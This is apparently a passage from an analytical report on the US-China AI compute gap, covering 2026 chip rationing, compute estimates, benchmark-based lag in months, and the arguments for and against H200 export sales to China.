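| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10^24 | 12 days |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | 43 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 191 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 4 years |

Epoch AI calls all of these estimates speculative except the one for Kimi. If they are roughly right, training GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations as training Kimi K2 Thinking. With more operations, a developer can train a larger model or use more data, and both usually improve the result. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because its training had used less computation.

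Still, 12 days on 10,000 chips is not very long, and Moonshot could probably have managed a longer run if it had needed chips for nothing else. But a developer also has to test each new idea by training a model with it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites the group's earlier finding that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and says other laboratories show the same pattern. With fewer chips, a developer can test fewer ideas or has to use smaller models, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

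Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also takes a lot of compute. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process makes the successful behaviour more likely. Suppose a developer has 100,000 programming tasks, and the model makes 16 attempts at each and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt. It has to generate 80 billion tokens:

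100,000 × 16 × 50,000 = 80 billion

A lab with a tenth of the chips would need ten times as long to do this, or would have to use fewer tasks or attempts. The shortage affects agents most because their tasks are long.

Serving customers takes chips away from all of this. Consider a company with a fixed fleet of 100,000 chips that must meet its users' demand before it does any research:

| Growth in demand | Chips serving users | Chips left for research |
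| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| 30% | 78,000 | 22,000 |
| 60% | 96,000 | 4,000 |

When demand grows by 30%, research loses 45% of its chips, and when it grows by 60%, research loses 90%. Buying another 36,000 chips would avoid the problem, but a company that can't do so has to turn customers away, raise prices or serve each customer with fewer chips. If better software halved the chips needed per user, the company in the last row would have 52,000 for research instead of 4,000. Chinese developers therefore have a strong reason to make inference more efficient, even if they care mainly about research.

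### Rationing in 2026

Chinese companies did all three of these things in early 2026. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that a severe shortage was leading developers and cloud companies to slow their services, restrict access and raise prices. An AI-generated digest published with the article gives the details:

| Company | What happened |
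| --- | --- |
| Zhipu | Cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level in January, raised prices in February and March, and gave subscribers refunds in April |
| Moonshot | Repeatedly restricted access to Kimi |
| MiniMax | Overloaded or suspended its service for software developers |
| DeepSeek | Had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March |
| ByteDance | Switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips |
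| Alibaba Cloud | Stopped selling its basic coding package in April; the premium one often sold out |

Tencent and Baidu also imposed periodic quotas on their cloud customers. Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work in several departments over the same holiday to free up computing power for its models. Lin had described this conflict between customers and research at the summit a few weeks earlier.

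Rationing shows that demand exceeded supply, but not that export controls were the cause. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that agents such as OpenClaw use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. That growth would have strained any company's supply of chips. In April, Anthropic, which can buy whatever Nvidia will sell it, also stopped covering OpenClaw and similar tools under its coding subscription. TSMC could not make advanced chips fast enough for its American customers. The Chinese companies also couldn't legally buy the best chips, even when Nvidia had some to sell.

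Publishing a model's parameters partly eases the developer's chip shortage, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. But those companies keep much of the revenue, which the developer could have spent on compute.

### How large is the compute gap?

Lin said that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. Independent estimates of the two countries' total compute support the lower end of his range. These estimates are usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

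According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. By those shares, Chinese companies owned about 1 million and the five American companies about 14 million.

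The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) calculates that rented chips could amount to 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that cloud companies could have been renting to them, not a likely amount. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips abroad supply 23% of China's compute, which would imply only about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

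| What counts as Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | American lead (five companies' 14 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips bought legally | 1 million | 14 times |
| Adding the median estimate of smuggling | 1.7 million | 8 times |
| Adding the low estimate of rentals as well | 2.3 million | 6 times |

The true American lead is somewhat larger, because the 14 million excludes American companies outside the top five. The comparison also favors China by counting Huawei's chips at their advertised speed. Epoch AI says Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the biggest source of compute in China by this measure, which may not reflect real performance. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) relays an older comparison that gave the United States about 70% of world compute and China 15%, roughly a fivefold lead. It also cites RAND, a US research institute, for a lead of up to tenfold in high-performance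 clusters. None of these estimates is close to a hundredfold lead.

A gap of that size is more plausible between individual laboratories. For December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute that five American developers were using:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
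| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI alone was probably using more compute than all Chinese companies legally owned. It rents nearly all of that compute, so it would barely appear in a list of chip owners. China's smaller total is also spread over many developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models and sees this as a strength, because China doesn't depend on any one of them. But it also means many of them use a small national stock of chips for similar experiments and training runs.

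OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, which left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Lin's estimate of a tenfold to hundredfold gap would be right if Alibaba's Qwen researchers had between about 8,700 and 87,000. Alibaba hasn't published the number, but both ends of that range are believable for a team that gets the compute left over after cloud customers are served. Lin's estimate may therefore describe Qwen's situation better than China's as a whole.

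### Money and permission

Chinese companies also spend much less. UBS estimates that China's leading internet companies spent about a tenth as much on capital investment in 2025 as their American peers. If both sides bought the same chips at the same prices, the difference in spending alone would give the Americans about ten times as much new compute, which is close to the actual gap.

Export controls also reduce spending, so that comparison may overstate how much money alone explains. A company that can't get the chips it wants has less reason to build data centres for them. GovCon Wire, summarising the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the controls had discouraged many Chinese companies from pursuing the most advanced AI. Capital spending also includes things like warehouses and ordinary servers, and one year's spending is not directly comparable with a stock of chips that companies built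 up over several years.

The balance seems to vary by company. For start-ups, money was a severe limit in 2025. Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million that year, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in the same year, based on Epoch AI's statement that OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 was roughly triple its 2025 spending. No change in export rules would have let Zhipu match that. The limit has since loosened, because Zhipu's market value reached $65 billion in July 2026. It could raise about six times its 2025 revenue by selling new shares worth 1% of that value.

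The largest Chinese companies have more money than they can spend on good chips. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan's testimony to Congress. Even without restrictions, Microsoft could buy about four and a half times as much as Alibaba. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were willing to order $35 billion of weaker Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat in Hong Kong. By then their main problem was that both Washington and Beijing were withholding permission for better chips.

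Even without any controls, the United States would probably still have several times as much compute as China, and its lead may grow. Chan noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

### How evaluators measure the lag

To compare models, evaluators combine the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A simple average has a weakness. If one model took mostly easy tests and another took mostly hard ones, their averages aren't comparable. Epoch AI and CAISI both handle this with methods from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats each model as a student and estimates its ability and the difficulty of the problems at the same time. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a problem is:

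chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when its ability equals the problem's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses whole benchmarks instead of single problems and adds a factor for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The lag in months is the time since the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now.

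CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that April. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek scored 800 points on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind.

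DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. A developer can tune its model to well-known public tests, deliberately or not, and tests on which every model scores above 90% can't show much of a gap. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it may not be neutral. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score.

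The statistics have problems too. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI benchmark data often differs from the human exam data that statisticians designed the standard methods for. CAISI's fit for DeepSeek used only 35 models, while a large exam has thousands of candidates. A single score also can't show that a model is excellent at one thing and poor at another.

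### The lag in months

When the researchers met in Beijing, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI had last tested a leading Chinese model in November 2025, when it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American models.

Epoch AI's scores also give some support to Tang's suspicion that the gap was widening. In July 2025, an Alibaba model scored 145.3 on the index, about two points below xAI's Grok 4, which came out the same month. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released more models by December, but all of them scored about the same or slightly lower. Meanwhile, the best American score rose to 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which widened the gap to almost nine points. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points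 either way, too little to explain the change. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier advances by about 14 points a year, so nine points is between seven and eight months of progress.

The gap then narrowed in the first half of 2026. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model six months older. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up at the frontier.

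Other tests of Kimi K3 don't support him. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), placed it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis' index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 is good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

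The gap was wider still in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, the best American models ran their own code on the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

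| Evaluator | Chinese model | Date | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best available at each time | 2023 to the summit | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |

Two estimates of the lag for open models in general, most of the best of which are Chinese, fall in the same range. The Decoder reported that UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, but the gap averaged eight points, which would be about seven months at the usual rate of progress. American models had probably been improving faster than usual, which makes the same difference in ability look shorter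 in months.

All of these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. China could take longer than that to reach today's American level. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projects that Chinese developers will match it roughly eight to eleven months after that release. Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead, since Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview since February and the company at first gave it only to selected organisations.

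Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These numbers are hard to interpret. For example, DeepSeek V4 scores only six percentage points below GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

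The October figure is the newest of these, and the trend may have changed since then. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Ahmed attributed it to export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop rivals from copying American models. Zhipu had released a newer model, GLM-5.4, a few days earlier.

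### Why the lag in models is shorter than the lag in chips

Chinese developers are further behind in compute than in model quality. A Chinese developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have had about 174,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so it would have passed 174,000 around May 2024. The Chinese developer would therefore be about 19 months behind in compute. Chinese models were only about seven months behind, so something was making up for roughly a year's lag in compute.

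Part of the answer is that extra compute improves models less than the size of the gap suggests. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 119 times as many training operations as Kimi K2 Thinking, yet scored only about two points higher. Kimi came out four months later and could draw on newer methods, but GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and outscored it with about an eighth as many operations. How well a developer uses its chips evidently matters a great deal.

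Chinese developers have worked hard to reduce the computation and memory their models need. One common technique is a mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time, so it does about a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of its size. Another technique is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the memory the parameters take up by three quarters, though Chan cites research showing that very low precision makes models worse. He believes Chinese companies use these methods largely out of necessity.

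Efficiency is a less secure advantage than chips, because American companies can use the same methods, many of which Chinese developers publish in detail. If a new technique doubles what every chip can do, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the capacity. Efficient methods help China most when American companies are slow to adopt them, or when extra compute no longer improves models much.

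After visiting an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society called the chip shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Chinese engineers were spending a lot of time adapting models to domestic chips, and that the most advanced training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips abroad. Some developers can now manage without Nvidia. According to Gul, the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

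Experts disagree about whether American export controls have worked. Paul Triolo said in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) that the attempt to slow China's advanced AI had failed at many levels. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal called it partly successful, because the controls had held back China's chip production even though many foreign chips still got in. Both based their views on how things turned out, and neither could show how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

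Some causes of the lag have little to do with chips. The speakers at the summit blamed caution and a lack of paying customers. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) finds that Chinese models' biggest weakness is long, complicated tasks, in which they lose track of information or make errors when using tools. It attributes this to American companies' more developed products and better access to data from real work, which they use to train their models. It estimates that China will need another one to two years to catch up in complex programming tasks. But access to this data also depends partly on chips. When Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription by 80%, it gave up a chance to learn from those customers.

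Chinese developers have made up for some of the missing compute by distilling American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and so benefits from training that another company paid for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale through networks of disguised accounts. Chan told Congress that the practice was serious but could improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories had also made real innovations. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes.

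*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If much of the progress comes from the United States, Chinese models could stay a few months behind for years even if China couldn't advance as quickly alone.

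Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the new limits on overseas chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. These accounts come from unnamed people, and companies hoping for looser rules have a reason to stress the damage. But they are more specific than anything the speakers said in January, because they connect the loss of particular chips to the delay of particular models. If Chinese developers do slow down in 2027, it will still be hard to tell how much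 the chip shortage contributed, since they are losing access to American models' answers at the same time.

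## What H200 sales could change

Beijing approved about 400,000 H200s for three companies in January 2026, and by July it was reportedly considering fewer than 200,000 for the whole industry. Far fewer chips than either total reached the mainland. The two totals still give a realistic idea of how much the policy could have eased the shortage if both governments had let the sales go ahead.

### What 200,000 or 400,000 chips would add

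The benefit of H200s depends on the work, since training mostly needs fast arithmetic and writing answers for users mostly needs fast memory. The table below shows how many of each other chip would match the H200 on both, using advertised speeds in every row but one. The advertised-speed comparison with Huawei's Ascend 910C comes from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The remaining row uses a finding by DeepSeek researchers, cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H200.

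| Equivalent chip | Compared by | 200,000 H200s | 400,000 H200s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | Arithmetic | 1.34 million | 2.67 million |
| Nvidia H20 | Memory bandwidth | 240,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Arithmetic | 264,000 | 528,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Memory bandwidth | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | DeepSeek's finding | 333,000 | 667,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Arithmetic | 396,000 | 792,000 |
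| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Memory bandwidth | 240,000 | 480,000 |

400,000 H200s would match 2.7 million H20s in arithmetic speed, but fewer than half a million in memory speed. They would have helped a company much more with training models than with serving users. The 950DT also has most of the H200's memory speed but only half its arithmetic speed. Beijing's July plan therefore made sensible use of a limited number of H200s by keeping them for training and favouring Chinese chips for inference.

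The next table compares the arithmetic speed of the same quantities with larger totals. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, was the largest in operation in December 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Nvidia figure follows from the Council's estimate that three million H200s would equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026.

| Compared with | Size in H200s | 200,000 H200s | 400,000 H200s |
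| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus, December 2025 | 275,000 | 73% | 145% |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 11% | 23% |
| Compute Chinese companies legally owned, end of 2025 | 1 million | 20% | 40% |
| Nvidia's projected output in 2026 | 33 million | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The last row is a rough substitute for a year of American purchases. It includes Nvidia's customers in other countries and leaves out chips from Google and other suppliers.

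So 400,000 H200s would have increased China's legally owned compute by 40%, at a cost to everyone else of about 1% of Nvidia's annual output. But developers' needs grow fast. The Council says that the computing power for a leading training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a 40% increase covers less than three months of growth:

log(1.4) ÷ log(4.2) ≈ 0.23 years

A single company could still have gained a lot. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 would take about 191 days on 10,000 H100s, so it should take about as long on the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in August. With 100,000 H200s, it would take 19 days if the larger cluster were equally efficient, and ByteDance could spend the rest of the year on experiments.

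The effect on inference is harder to estimate. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, about as many as OpenAI reported. The calculation presumably assumes ordinary chatbot use, but a few million people running coding agents all day could use up the same capacity.

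### Old chips in a real cluster

People at Chinese technology companies told the Wall Street Journal in January that the H200 was no longer good enough to train the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) disagreed, arguing that a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more, and estimated the extra cost.

An eight-chip server with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, does 2.25 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an eight-chip H200 server. At the rental prices IFP used, 2.25 H200 servers cost 23% more than one B300 server. They also draw 52% more power and need about 2.25 times as much networking equipment. IFP assumed that servers make up 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%. An H200 cluster of the same total speed would then cost:

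0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

times as much. IFP's own figure is about 1.5, perhaps because a bigger network needs extra layers of switches. ByteDance could probably afford that, and IFP expected the Chinese government to subsidise part of the difference.

Nvidia advertised a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell over the H200 in inference. IFP divided that figure by 2 because developers were not yet using Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic at scale, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. It also divided by 3.5 because Nvidia's test used a large model that needed 64 closely linked chips, while Nvidia sells H200s in linked groups of only eight.

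30 ÷ (2 × 2.5 × 3.5) ≈ 1.7

The 3.5 figure is the weakest step. IFP reasoned that Nvidia had once advertised links for 256 Hopper chips and that Chinese engineers might get this to work again. If they couldn't, IFP's industry contacts expected Blackwell to have an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times per dollar on typical large models. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* misreports these cost comparisons as differences in speed.

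IFP also pointed out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips. This was good evidence that Hoppers were still useful, but not of how long they would remain so. Companies don't document every cluster, and IFP estimated that Blackwells already provided nearly twice as much computing power worldwide as Hoppers. IFP also calculated that an H200 cluster would deliver only a fifth as much training per dollar as a B300 cluster if developers learned to train large models with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot process directly.

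Chinese opinion also varied. Wang and Delach cite a *Securities Times* report that chips like the H100 and H200 were still preferred for training. They also cite a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview for the claim that the H200 sold to China could not train trillion-parameter models. That claim was probably about the H20, because Washington did not yet allow H200 sales.

The industry sources were right that a few thousand H200s would not let a Chinese company match OpenAI. If the company had gathered hundreds of thousands in one place, the chip's age would mainly have raised its costs.

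### Models of larger sales

Most published forecasts assumed far more than 400,000 chips. IFP compared the computing power that each country would obtain from chips produced in 2026, leaving out older stock. It modelled nine export scenarios, which gave these ranges for the American lead:

| Scenario | Blackwells using 8-bit numbers | Blackwells using 4-bit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
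| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The ranges in the second row depend mainly on Chinese demand. IFP assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have on the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Trump had refused to let Nvidia sell them, but would get 70% as much computing power. It then added as much as $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some smuggling of Blackwells. It also assumed that where supply was tight, manufacturers might make H200s for China instead of Blackwells for Americans.

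The lead falls so steeply because China starts with very little. If the United States has 21 units and China has one, another four units for China bring the ratio down to about four to one.

The Council on Foreign Relations assumed sales of three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. It reasoned that Nvidia, which had earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, could plausibly sell 9% of its 2026 output there. China could not match three million H200s with a year of its own production until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the three million equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as Colossus.

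The same assumptions show what a smaller quantity would do. The Council's high estimate for Huawei in 2026 was two million chips, equivalent to roughly 1.26 million H200s. Moving H200s from Nvidia's other customers to China changes the ratio as follows:

| H200s sold to China in 2026 | Nvidia's remaining output compared with China's new supply |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26 times |
| 200,000 | 23 times |
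| 400,000 | 20 times |
| 3 million | 7 times |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise argued that the effect depends on whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

In January BIS capped exports of each chip to China at half its American sales, and analysts calculated what the cap would allow. Their percentages look alarming partly because they assumed low Chinese production. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimated that one million H200s would increase the compute China installed in 2026 by 250% over domestic chips alone. That implies domestic production equivalent to 400,000 H200s, about a third of the Council's high estimate from a month earlier. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expected the cap to allow almost 900,000 chips, more than twice what it expected Chinese factories to make.

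| Source of the estimate | Chinese output in 2026, in H200s | Increase from 400,000 H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 1.26 million | 32% |
| Epoch AI, if all 1.5 million Ascends are 950s | 760,000 | 53% |
| CNAS | Under 450,000 | Over 89% |
| McGuire | 400,000 | 100% |
| IAPS | Under 360,000 | Over 112% |

The Council chose a high figure to avoid exaggerating the effect of exports. Even with that figure, 400,000 H200s would have added substantially to a year's supply.

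### The case for selling

**Revenue.** Jensen Huang put the Chinese data-centre market at $50 billion in 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the H200 alone could earn $10 billion a year, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the technology writer Ben Thompson, who argued that such revenue funds the research that keeps American companies ahead.

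Rush Doshi, a China specialist and former US official, replied at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing that Nvidia could already earn this money by selling to Americans. He also doubted that the sales would create American jobs, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. His first point holds as long as American customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, as they did in 2026. Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year even though it earned almost nothing from H200s in China until the summer.

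The H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as Blackwell chips and similar packaging, so IFP warned that making more H200s for China could mean making fewer Blackwell chips. Each H200 has six memory stacks, so the roughly 600,000 in Hong Kong in early November held about 3.6 million stacks at a time when memory was scarce.

**Dependence on American technology.** White House officials wanted approved Chinese buyers to stay about 18 months behind the best American chips, Albergotti reports. The buyers would keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA and put less effort into an alternative. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, made this argument more generally in January, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," according to the bureau.

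Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania replied at the Council's briefing that attempts to flood the Chinese market and drive out domestic investment had failed in every other product category for 20 to 30 years. He gave no examples to support this sweeping claim. Chris McGuire, another former official, accepted the goal of spreading American technology but said it should mean American chips in American clouds running American models. A sale to Alibaba provides only the chips, which Alibaba can use to compete with American clouds and models.

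Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the Council's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it while building its own. If so, Chinese companies could depend on CUDA for years and still switch away from it later.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that selling China "lagging" chips could take market share from Huawei. The plan was based on the assumption that Huawei was a serious competitor. Officials had concluded that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system performed about as well as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, and that Huawei might make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

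John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, answered in a letter to the Commerce Department four days after Trump's announcement. He pointed out that CloudMatrix needed more than five times as many chips to beat Nvidia's system, and argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the speed of one machine. He also noted that the 910C had relied on foreign dies and memory. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds in 2026 supports Moolenaar.

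Sacks's argument also has an economic problem. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each H200 sold to a Chinese company adds to China's total supply of chips, as IFP argued, and leaves no Ascend unsold. H200 sales would hurt Huawei only if they reduced its prices, discouraged investment in its factories or kept programmers from learning its software. Those effects are possible over several years, but Beijing could offset them with subsidies or by requiring companies to buy Chinese chips.

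### The case against selling

**Faster training.** McGuire said that computing power was the only part of AI in which the United States had a big advantage, and that China matched or exceeded it in data, talent, algorithms, electricity and applications. With unlimited computing power, he said, DeepSeek and others could easily get much closer to the frontier and might even release frontier models. According to Albergotti, the White House answered that the H200 was a generation old and that too few would reach China to matter.

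A few thousand H200s would not help China much, but sales that small would also weaken the case for selling, because they would not earn Nvidia much money or make Chinese programmers dependent on CUDA. To get those benefits, the administration had to accept sales large enough to help Chinese developers too.

**Competition abroad.** Executives at leading American AI companies told Albergotti anonymously that they worried most about data centres in other countries. They expected Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips to offer cheap AI services around the world. Officials doubted that Chinese companies could compete seriously with American cloud providers. The January rule later partly addressed the executives' concern by keeping a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres abroad. McGuire noted that a Chinese company could still use H200s in China and send its Huawei chips overseas.

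**Military use.** Horowitz said the Chinese military wanted Nvidia chips and could use them to adopt AI faster. This worried him because the military was also trying to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. IAPS cites dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and procurement records that show interest in surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes. It argues that nobody outside China can confirm who uses a chip once it arrives there.

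BIS responded by requiring exporters to certify that military users would not get access. McGuire found such certifications hard to believe for companies like Tencent, which has known links to the Chinese military, and said BIS had little means of proving one false. An Nvidia spokesman told Albergotti that the company's chips were "not weapons, arms, or atomic bombs", which is true but doesn't address the concern about military software.

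The size of the military risk is unclear. A military that uses DeepSeek's published models can run them on chips it already has, so blocking H200 sales would not prevent that use. H200s would matter more if they led to better models or let the military run existing ones on a larger scale. Unlike the forecasts about national computing power, the military objection could apply to a shipment of a few thousand chips.

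**Lost leverage.** Doshi said that Trump had given up the controls without getting anything in return, since the two governments had settled their dispute over soybeans and critical minerals weeks earlier. AsiaOne, however, says Washington and Beijing negotiated the arrangement. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Beijing's reluctance to admit the chips fits Doshi's better. Liu added that by imposing controls and then relaxing them, Washington had taught Beijing that the US would back down under pressure.

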